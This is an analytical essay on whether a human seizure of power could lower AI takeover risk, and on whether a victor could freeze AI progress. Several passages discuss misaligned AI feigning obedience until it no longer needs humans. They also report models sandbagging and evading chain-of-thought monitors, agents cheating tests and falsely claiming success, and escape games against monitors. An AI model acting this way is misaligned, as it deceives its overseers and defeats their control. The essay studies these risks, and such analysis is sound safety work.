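| 5% | never | never | never |
| 30% | 22% | 0% | never |
| 50% | 44% | 29% | 0% |
| 75% | 72% | 64% | 50% |

Someone who puts the risk of AI takeover at 30% and thinks a dictator would waste 30% of the future gains nothing from a seizure, even if the victor then handles AI perfectly. If Davidson is right that human takeover is worse than AI takeover, a seizure increases the expected loss whatever the victor does about AI.

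Hubinger's distinction also makes Finnveden's correction more serious. If coups succeed mostly where alignment is easy, those are also the cases where AI takeover was unlikely and where Davidson's case for preferring AI takeover is strongest. The one-tenth figure is easier to defend where alignment is hard, but the victor would also find it hardest to reduce *r* in those cases.

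## Whether AI that obeyed during the seizure shows that its successors will

By the end of a coup, the AI is running the army and the ministries and could probably keep control of them. Instead, it hands control to the plotters, which Finnveden takes as a sign that alignment is working. The victor would probably draw the same conclusion, and might treat it as permission to build a stronger AI.

The participant who expects foreign competition to continue isn't convinced, because a misaligned AI may still find a human ruler useful after the coup. A president can sign treaties, calm foreign governments and give orders that officers follow out of habit. An AI that removed him immediately would lose all of that, and might start a war it could not yet win.

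### How much the handover proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that before the coup the AI is as likely to be aligned with the plotters as not. An aligned AI certainly hands over power, and a misaligned one plays along with probability *q*. After a handover, the probability that the AI is aligned is

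0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*q*) = 1 / (1 + *q*).

If *q* is 0.1, the probability rises from 50% to 91%. If *q* is 0.8, it rises only to 56%. For someone who started at 80% before the coup, it rises to 98% or 83% respectively. So Finnveden and his critic could agree about everything that happened in the coup and still draw very different conclusions, because they disagree about how often a misaligned AI would pretend to be aligned.

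Whether the AI's obedience is evidence about its successors depends mostly on what it could gain by waiting. An AI that could run a country by itself, and expected its controllers to retrain it next month, would have a good reason to keep power immediately. If it still needed people to repair its chip factories, and expected its controllers to give it more equipment every year, it would do better to hand over power and wait. Early AI is closer to the second case, because it may be unable to hold a country without human help. If so, it gives up very little by obeying. The handover would be much better evidence if the AI were far more capable, but the victor would then already face the hard alignment problem.

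*q* could still be low. Waiting is risky for a misaligned AI, since its controllers may replace it with a model that has different goals. Waiting also takes cunning, and many misaligned systems might be erratic instead. An erratic system would probably reveal its misalignment at some point in a coup that lasted weeks. I don't know of any way to measure *q* for a system that nobody has built, and anything from 0.1 to 0.8 seems defensible.

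An AI's long service after the coup is weaker evidence of alignment than the ruler might hope. Suppose the AI starts with a 50% probability of being aligned, then passes up five chances to betray the ruler. If a misaligned AI would pass up each chance with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it would pass up all five only 33% of the time, and the probability that this AI is aligned would rise to 75%. But the chances aren't independent. An AI that is waiting until it no longer needs people has the same reason to wait each time, so after the first chance, the ruler may learn almost nothing from the other four.

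The ruler could look for better evidence than obedience. In a separate discussion, Finnveden considers deals in which a company compensates a model for revealing that it is misaligned, and he thinks much of the benefit would be the information. If a model that everyone trusted responded to a serious offer by revealing hidden aims, that could be nearly as alarming as catching it acting on them. But the model would have to believe the offer, and a ruler who has just broken his oath to the constitution would have trouble convincing it. If the model turned the deal down, the ruler wouldn't know whether it had nothing to reveal or didn't trust him.

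Even the 91% applies only to the AI that carried out the coup. Its successor will be a different system, trained on new tasks and perhaps designed differently, and people will be able to check less of its work. Suppose that an aligned early AI leads to an aligned successor 80% of the time. Ignoring the chance that a misaligned AI produces an aligned successor by luck, the 91% falls to 73% after one generation, and the 56% to 44%. How realistic the 80% is depends on whether the methods that kept the early AI obedient still work on a more capable one.

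### Whether weaker systems can oversee stronger ones

Researchers can study part of that question now by having weak AI models supervise stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set up contests between a "Guard", which tries to keep another model in check, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. They recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini across many pairs of models and compared the results with the models' general ability.

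The study used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge has to pick the correct answer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates and decides who has won.

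Greater ability did not always help the Houdinis, the models evading oversight. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis did about as well as weaker ones. In Mafia both sides improved, but the Guards improved faster. In Backdoor Code, however, Houdinis gained more from extra ability than Guards did, mostly because they got better at writing faulty programs that still ran. They got no better at hiding the faults. If oversight of real systems resembled Debate, a victor could expect to keep up with stronger AI for longer than if it resembled Backdoor Code.

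Engels and colleagues then estimated how well oversight would work across a large gap in ability. They measured this on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. The table shows the Guards' estimated chance of success when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
| --- | --- |
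| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge who picked at random in Debate would be right half the time, so its large lead over the other results is less impressive than it looks. The rates fall further as the gap grows. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), an earlier study found a similar pattern, in which weak models could judge strong ones in some conditions but not once the gap became too large.

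These estimates already allow for closing the gap in small steps, as a victor that scaled slowly would try to do. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. In some of the hypothetical games they analysed, taking several small steps raised that chance from about 5% to about 95%. But small steps help only if the overseer has an advantage over a model of equal ability. If the model has the advantage, one large step is better, because each extra step gives the overseer another chance to lose.

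I wouldn't read the table as a forecast for the victor. The researchers told every Houdini to try to beat its Guard, so the figures estimate how often oversight would stop a hostile model, not how often a successor would be hostile. The researchers also calculated the results for several steps from single-step contests between models from 2025 or earlier. Real overseers could have far more resources. Finnveden notes that overseers of superhuman systems are supposed to keep up by using more computing power than the systems they oversee, and a victor that owned every data centre could assign thousands of copies of its early AI to check one new model. The four games hardly test this, though the Guards in Mafia start with a five-to-one majority.

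The same paper has a formula for the risk if the victor keeps building. If each new generation has a chance *p* of escaping control for good, the chance of still being in control after *n* generations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 10%, that chance falls below half at the seventh generation. A victor that built one generation a year would get there in seven years, and one that built a generation every five years would take 35. The slower victor gets 28 more years in power but has run the same total risk by the seventh generation. The longer gaps reduce that risk only if research during them lowers *p*. If research cut *p* to 2%, the chance of still being in control after seven generations would be about 87%.

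### What AI companies reported about their newer models

Games with assigned roles can't show how real successors will behave. AI companies have somewhat better evidence, because each new model replaces one they have already tested and used.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. These models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer or act, and OpenAI uses automated monitors to check it for signs of misbehaviour. Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote there, and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade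 the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's system card describes the drop in monitorability as "substantial".

OpenAI got these results largely by instructing the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do under pressure but give little reason to think it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Still, although Astra appears to behave better than Sol, OpenAI can see less of what it is doing. A misaligned model that controls what it reveals is more likely to pass as aligned, which raises *q* and makes a clean record weaker evidence that a successor is aligned.

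Later models may be even harder to read. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that Astra itself alarmed them less than the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, warned OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. This is a reason to think a seizure could help, since a victor with no rivals could ban unreadable designs and accept slower or more expensive AI.

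Anthropic became less confident over the same summer. In July 2026 it released Claude Opus 5 and reported no new concerning alignment properties compared with Claude Fable 5, which it had judged to pose very low alignment risk. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes Anthropic's assessment of the risk from Opus 5 as "very low", but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. In an August risk report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. On 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it described the new level as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

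The rating was still "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, although that model had the best scores to date on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). So Anthropic now seems a little less confident that it understands its newer models, despite the good audit scores. The change doesn't mean that they behave worse. The victor should perhaps be similarly cautious about its own AI's good behaviour in the coup.

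Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment unlikely in its current ones. The company supports this with other evidence, including experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour and an assessment of the current models. It also acknowledges as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A victor could reason similarly about a successor only slightly stronger than its early AI, if the victor was also willing to run the other tests. The inference is much weaker for a model that can do things its predecessors could not, such as run a war without people.

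### Whether early AI could align the next generation

The best reply to these doubts is that the victor can use its early AI, if it really is aligned, to develop new alignment methods before building anything stronger. This would also ease the victor's shortage of trusted people, since the AI can be copied many times and need not learn anything more about the plot.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, two of whom were at Anthropic, tested an early version of this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents ten known faults to reduce in other models. The faults included deception, power seeking, telling users what they want to hear, and answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance.

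For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another model checked the code against the rules, which banned using test data and copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it on several public tests. The agents could read one another's results and build on them. The researchers threw out any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

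For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and to most of the longer conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke the fault. But when agents tried to improve the score on only one test, the gains didn't carry over to others.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods. The participants submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so partly reflected luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They also found that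 starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to the results, which may be more useful for a victor to know. They estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, while they paid the people $150 an hour.

One smaller experiment comes closer to the victor's position. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 achieved its result with only about 2,400 training examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the capability gap was small: on an index of general capability, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158.

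So a weaker model can do useful work on a slightly stronger one, at least if people have already identified the faults and built tests for them. For superintelligence, much of the work would be finding out which faults to look for. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to check. They didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a victor building a stronger model would certainly do. They also worry that some failures will appear only over days of independent work. Each experiment would then take much longer, and alignment research could fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. A victor without rivals could wait for the slow experiments, but it would have more trouble writing tests for failures that nobody has imagined.

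The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But the researchers caught the cheating partly by reading the agents' reasoning, and they note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A workforce whose reasoning was as hard to monitor as Astra's would be more difficult to police.

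### How a flaw could pass down the chain

A misaligned AI could sabotage this research, and a victor that trained a secret loyalty into its first model would have extra reason to fear that. Four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that the research could also go wrong when no AI is sabotaging it. They describe a process in which each generation of AI, with people's help, does the research needed to align the next. The project has to estimate how likely each new model is to be secretly pursuing its own aims. If the estimate is low enough, the model joins the workforce and helps assess its successor.

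They think such a project could become confident in a badly misaligned model, because many judgements in alignment research have no clear answer to check against. Researchers can fairly easily verify that an experiment was run correctly, but not whether an honesty test in a laboratory shows that a model will be honest when it commands an army. If people often get such judgements wrong in the same way, and train AI to produce research that people approve of, the AI will tend to repeat their mistakes, especially the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

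The flaws of current models suggest how this might begin. Bowkis and colleagues cite findings that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can usually catch this in a program, but it would be harder to catch in a long argument about the psychology of a new kind of mind, especially if the early AI produced a thousand such arguments a week.

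Suppose the victor's early AI designs a test for honesty that really measures whether answers sound honest to people. It successfully trains the second generation to pass the test. The second generation then helps align the third using the same test, perhaps in a more demanding version, because the test appears to have worked. By the fifth generation, the victor has four reports showing steady improvement in honesty and a model that is extremely good at sounding honest. Nobody has lied to the victor, and every AI in the chain may have done its best to follow orders.

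The four reports all depend on the same test, so they are less reassuring than four independent reports would be. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe but all rest on one theory of how models behave. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of danger starts at 50% and each paper independently doubles the odds that the model is safe. Ten papers would reduce the danger to about 0.1%. But if, even after reading the papers, there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false and the papers are worthless, the danger is about 5%, roughly 50 times higher. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share such a mistake, since they have the same training and much the same blind spots.

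In most sciences, researchers eventually find a result that a wrong theory can't explain. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through an ether, and abandoned the idea after experiments failed to detect it and Einstein offered a better theory. Being wrong for decades did them little harm. But a victor that relied on a false theory of alignment might discover the mistake only when a superintelligence stopped obeying it.

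Later generations of AI might also correct earlier mistakes. A more capable generation could notice that its predecessors' honesty test was poor, and would say so if it was aligned. The victor could help by keeping a second family of models with different training, having people check the most important judgements, and giving its AI problems whose answers experts know but the AI doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest research of this kind, along with ways of breaking hard judgements into easier ones. They think the main methods still have serious gaps, partly because some of the smaller judgements remain hard and partly because nobody has a good way to combine correlated answers. If the victor held power for decades, it could spend them working on those gaps.

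The danger of the chain depends a good deal on how it fails. The early AI might correctly conclude that it doesn't know how to align the next generation. The victor would still be in control, and could stop there for as long as it could keep everyone else from building stronger AI. But if the early AI wrongly concludes that it has aligned the next generation, the victor would see no reason to stop.

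## Whether the victor could hold AI at its current level

A victor that decides to stop advancing AI must also make everyone else stop, including its own engineers. The most detailed plans for this come from people who want governments to halt AI by agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want governments to prevent superintelligence until somebody can make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains their draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. A victor could skip the negotiations, but it would still need most of the treaty's inspectors, registers and bans.

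### What a freeze has to control

Chips are the easiest part to watch, because so few companies can make good ones. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out in a 2026 essay that the supply depends heavily on firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher et al., 2026) adds the three companies that sell chip-design software. Agents inside perhaps a dozen companies could count every new chip and check that new designs were no faster than old ones. Chips already sold are harder to find, and Scher's paper proposes looking for them with supply-chain records, electricity data, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

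Large data centres are also hard to hide, since they need big buildings and a lot of power. The draft treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to quite small companies.

Training runs are harder to police, because the chips that run an existing model can also train a new one. The victor can't destroy the chips, since its army and ministries depend on them, so inspectors have to determine what each large cluster is doing. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need continuing physical access until someone develops tamper-resistant on-chip controls. Their proposed treaty forbids training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and requires approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. An H100 chip can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> calculations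 a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup> calculations and four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

Limits on training are much less useful if someone steals a model. A model is only a file, and a thief who copies it immediately has AI at the frozen level. If the model is good enough, the thief can also use it to do AI research. The thief still needs chips to run it. Guards and good computer security can protect models that the victor keeps to itself, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

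Research on AI methods is the hardest thing to control. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Most people don't own that many chips, but Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world. Researchers can also memorize an idea and take it across a border.

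Better methods also weaken every limit on computing power, because a training run of a size that is harmless this year may produce a much stronger model next year. Carlsmith suggests tightening the limits over time to compensate. If methods improved tenfold every year, the victor would have to divide its limit by ten every year to keep AI at the same level. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would fall to 10<sup>21</sup> after three years, and eight H100 chips could do that many in about three days.

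### How soon a hidden project could catch up

Suppose a hidden project has a share *s* of the computing power that went into the best model before the freeze. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, the project can match that model after

*t* = log(1/*s*) / log(*g*) years.

A project with a tenth of the computing power needs methods ten times as efficient, and the formula gives how long it takes to get them. The formula applies to a project that starts with the best existing methods and whose computing power stays the same. If the project's methods are a year out of date, it needs one more year.

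Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. That makes *g* about 2.8. A project with 10% of the computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Most later estimates of *g* are higher, which would make these times shorter.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Project with 10% | Project with 1% | Project with 0.1% |
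| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8 times | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 6.6 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of ability. They used three families of Llama models to estimate how much ability rises with computing power alone, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. Their estimate depends heavily on which family they use, and ranges from no gain at all to 50 times a year. With no gain, the hidden project never catches up, while at 50 times a year a project with 10% of the computing power catches up in seven months. *The least understood driver of AI progress*,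 a later review from Epoch AI, the research group where Ho works, gives a best guess of ten times a year and an 80% range of two to 50.

The highest figures come from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). For each of several levels of ability, he tracked the least computing power any model had used to reach it, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% range of two to 200.

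The results for single levels of ability ranged from about two to 30,000 times a year, which suggests that the method is very sensitive to a few unusual models. A commenter on the full post suspected that large, inefficient models such as Grok 3 had inflated the result. Scher removed two of them and still got a median of 16, though the average fell to 44. The commenter conceded the point but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. Even so, his own forecast for one level of ability implied a nearly 13-fold fall in a year.

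Scher measured how fast developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached. Those developers can train on the stronger model's answers, and they know the goal is possible. That fits a hidden project working its way up to the frozen level. A project that goes well beyond that level should worry the victor more, but it has no stronger model to copy, so its progress may be slower. Suppose such a project has 10% of the old frontier's computing power and wants a system that would have needed 100 times the old frontier's with the old methods. It then needs methods a thousand times as efficient. The last column of the table gives the time needed to develop them if *g* stays the same beyond the frontier.

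### Why a freeze would slow the hidden project

All these estimates come from a period when thousands of people worked openly on AI and had more chips every year. A ban would change those conditions. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, social stigma and the loss of investment would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

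It is unclear how much progress would slow as a result. If a tenth of the effort meant a tenth of the speed, a project that would have caught up in one year would need ten. But progress could slow by less, because the researchers who carried on might be the most able and large companies duplicate a lot of one another's work. If the speed only halved, the project would need two years. A government that ran the project itself would also fear the penalties much less.

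The shortage of chips would probably slow the project too. In experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was about six times as efficient as an older design in small training runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Much of the measured progress in methods may therefore come from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, which a hidden project can't do. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a similar finding from a University of Chicago team, that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. A project with eight chips might think of a design as important as the transformer without being able to tell that it was better than existing ones.

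But Epoch AI also suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data, and notes that models improved in a recent year when the computing power for training hardly grew. A hidden project could use a stolen model to write and select its data. It could also have the model do the research, although the chips running it would then be unavailable for experiments. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal for an agreed slowdown, one participant thought that about 90% of progress in methods depended on scale, and so largely discounted the danger from small laboratories. Another replied that the plan includes significant attempts to slow research on methods anyway.

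Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power. He calls the difficulty of controlling research a serious and possibly fatal obstacle to a pause lasting decades. The table is consistent with his judgement if a freeze makes progress several times slower. If a freeze hardly slows progress, even a few years looks optimistic unless the victor can keep hidden projects very small.

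### How far the victor's control reaches

A victor that rules one country can probably enforce a freeze at home. Carlsmith thinks a government that banned AI research and seriously tried to enforce the ban would deter most of it. But foreign research would continue, so the victor could slow down only for as long as its advantage lasted, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a pause by both the United States and China, without worldwide enforcement, might last a couple of years. By the formula, a foreign rival with half the victor's computing power would need eight months to catch up at 2.8 times a year and under four at ten times. The rival could also buy more chips, since it would have no need to hide.

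The victor could try to cut off the rival's supply of chips. An American dictator would need help from the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, which might refuse, and the rival would keep the chips it already had. Attacking the rival's data centres might work better but could start a war. If the rival has nuclear weapons and fears that the victor is about to make them useless, it may attack first.

An agreement might be possible, because the rival also has reasons to fear superintelligence. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a country that builds superintelligence alone runs a 50% risk of human extinction, but the risk falls to 10% if neither country rushes. A government that believed those figures could prefer to wait, provided it trusted the victor to wait too.

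Even a sincere agreement could fail. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* treats the collapse of an agreed slowdown as a bigger risk than a secret project. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports that the plan's authors overwhelmingly expect a secret Chinese project to fail if the inspections work as intended. One proposed safeguard would let each side destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that detecting the cheating could take days, and that by then AI might have improved itself enormously, or the cheating side might have copied its models and methods to safety and gained a head start in rebuilding.

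A victor that rules the world doesn't depend on a treaty that other countries could leave. It also avoids a problem that Carlsmith sees in any shared system for approving the next step in AI. Inspectors from rival countries would need to study a project's methods to judge whether it was safe, and some might pass those methods to secret projects at home. A victor that imposes the rules on everyone can keep the best methods to itself.

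The victor would need extraordinary surveillance to hold AI at its current level. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice searches, sting operations and software that monitors researchers' computers. His estimates of how many people might need monitoring range from thousands, counting only technical staff at leading AI companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. A victor with a million copies of the early AI could assign 20 copies to each of 50,000 researchers, but each copy would have to monitor 20 people if the victor had to watch 20 million engineers.

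Carlsmith is much more frightened by the system needed to be highly confident of catching secret research than by controls on chips. A dictator may not mind such a system, and may already have built much of it to stay in power. But if enforcing the freeze means watching everyone at work and at home, it makes the human takeover worse. In the earlier calculation, measures that lower *r*, the remaining risk of AI takeover, also raise *h*, the share of the future's value lost to human takeover.

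The apparatus might also work less well for a dictator than for a group of elected governments. Scher's first choice for finding secret projects is whistleblowers, and his model is an American programme that has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010 and protects them from retaliation. He also suggests offering asylum to their families. Under a single world ruler, no other country could offer asylum, and an engineer who reported a general's secret laboratory could be in danger if the ruler had ordered it. Bans also work better when people agree with them. Most biologists don't want to clone a human being, so governments need few inspectors to stop them. Some AI researchers would welcome a freeze on similar grounds, but others might see secret research as their best chance of overthrowing the dictator.

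The victor could replace informants with AI that reads every program and message. Scher warns that such reviewers would have to resist attempts to trick them and not sabotage the inspections. If the victor wrongly trusted its early AI, an untrustworthy system would decide which secret projects to report.

### Whether early AI can keep the victor in power

A freeze on AI would last only while a government willing to enforce it stayed in power. Some opponents of slowing AI argue that current technology could already make a dictatorship permanent. If every citizen had to wear an ankle bracelet that recorded speech and movement, and a language model reviewed the recordings, the police would know about any protest before it began. On this view, a long pause would give dictators time to spread such systems until no free country remained.

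The usual objection is that even with surveillance, no one can rule alone. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011) that every leader depends on a circle of essential supporters and must keep rewarding them. The ankle bracelets may reveal a plot among the students, but the ruler still needs officers to arrest them, and the officers can plot too. This objection would weaken as early AI replaced the officers, though the ruler would still need soldiers until there were enough robots.

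Many dictators have held power into old age without AI. Of about 55 authoritarian leaders in power in 2015, 11 were at least 69 years old, and many others have died in office of natural causes. Most rebellions fail, and those that succeed often install another dictator. So early AI could plausibly keep a victor in power for life, especially against its own unarmed citizens.

The freeze has to outlast the victor, and each new ruler could end it. A ruler might use early AI to stop his heirs from doing so, for example by training the models that run the data centres to refuse any order to build something stronger. But his heirs could retrain those models unless he had made the models resist retraining, and avoiding models that no human can correct is a large part of the freeze's purpose.

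None of this would protect the victor from a foreign power with much better AI. An army whose AI is frozen at its current level might last only a few days against weapons that a superintelligence had designed, even if it easily controls the capital.

### Guns in Japan and the American atomic bomb

The best-known story of a ruler holding back a weapon comes from Japan. Portuguese traders brought firearms in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in huge numbers. The Tokugawa family, which won control of the country in 1600, licensed gun-making and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) as proof that a society can give up an advanced weapon.

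Historians of Japan give a more complicated account. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes a countryside with many guns, which farmers used for hunting and for driving animals off their crops. The shogun and the regional lords also kept guns in their armouries. But the guns largely stopped improving, and Japanese soldiers still had matchlocks when European armies had moved on to much better weapons. The government's controls contributed to this, but after the last big rebellion, in 1638, Japan had almost nobody left to fight and little reason to pay for better guns.

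The Tokugawa kept the weapon they had and stopped developing it, which makes Japan a closer match for a freeze than it is in Perrin's version. Japan also shows that a ruler without rivals can keep a technology from advancing for two centuries. But demand for guns fell with the fighting, whereas people would want better AI in peacetime for medicine, business and much else. The freeze also didn't bind other countries. In 1853 American warships arrived with far better guns, and within 15 years the Tokugawa government had fallen in a civil war in which both sides used imported rifles. An ocean and a lack of foreign interest had protected Japan for generations, while a national victor in the AI race would be protected for months or a few years.

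The American nuclear monopoly is closer to that victor's position. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and in 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused. Some Americans favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb of its own, but the government never attacked. The country had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe in response.

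Secrecy did little to delay the Soviet atomic bomb. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. The bomb's design closely followed the American one, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet scientists would have needed only a year or two more without the spies. The Soviet project also needed uranium mines and enormous factories, which are much harder to hide than a small group of AI researchers with eight chips.

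The United States then had to decide whether to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort. President Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and in January 1950 ordered the work to go ahead. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a less powerful design the next year.

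Herbert York, a physicist who had run an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited to build the hydrogen bomb, because it could have caught up in time if the Soviet Union had gone first. Holloway's history makes it hard to believe that waiting would have stopped Stalin, whose physicists had been working on the bomb since 1948. York and Holloway could both be right, since a country with a large enough lead may be able to wait safely even if its rival carries on. Waiting would be riskier with AI, because a rival that built a superintelligence first might not leave the victor time to catch up.

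A dictator who had just seized power by force might be more willing than Truman to attack a rival, and early AI might give him better weapons. But even when the United States had the only atomic bombs, it did not stop the Soviet Union from building one or know when it would succeed. The United States decided to pursue the more powerful hydrogen bomb about five months after losing its monopoly.

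## Whether the victor would want to wait

A freeze on AI would probably slow medicine too. The victor can expect to die before a thirty-year freeze ends, while many of his younger subjects would live to benefit from stronger AI. If he believes that a superintelligence could cure ageing, he may therefore be in a hurry even with no rivals left.

Rulers have wanted longer lives before. China's First Emperor sent expeditions to look for an elixir of immortality. In September 2025 a live television broadcast picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, talking about organ transplants and the chance of living to 150.

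### Why a high risk can be worth taking

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how long people should wait before launching a system that might kill them all or might give them very long lives. He takes a person-affecting stance, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He argues that for them, building superintelligence is like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so people would also die if it were never built.

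His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Suppose a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

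or when *x* is below about 97%. Most of that tolerance comes from the 1,400 years. If a superintelligence only raised the average from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Waiting a year reduces the risk of disaster, but some people die during that year who would otherwise have lived to see the benefits. Let *m* be the yearly death rate now (2.5% for people with 40 years left), *n* the much lower rate after a successful launch, and *k* the rate at which research shrinks the risk. Rearranging Bostrom's formula shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

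(*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *k*).

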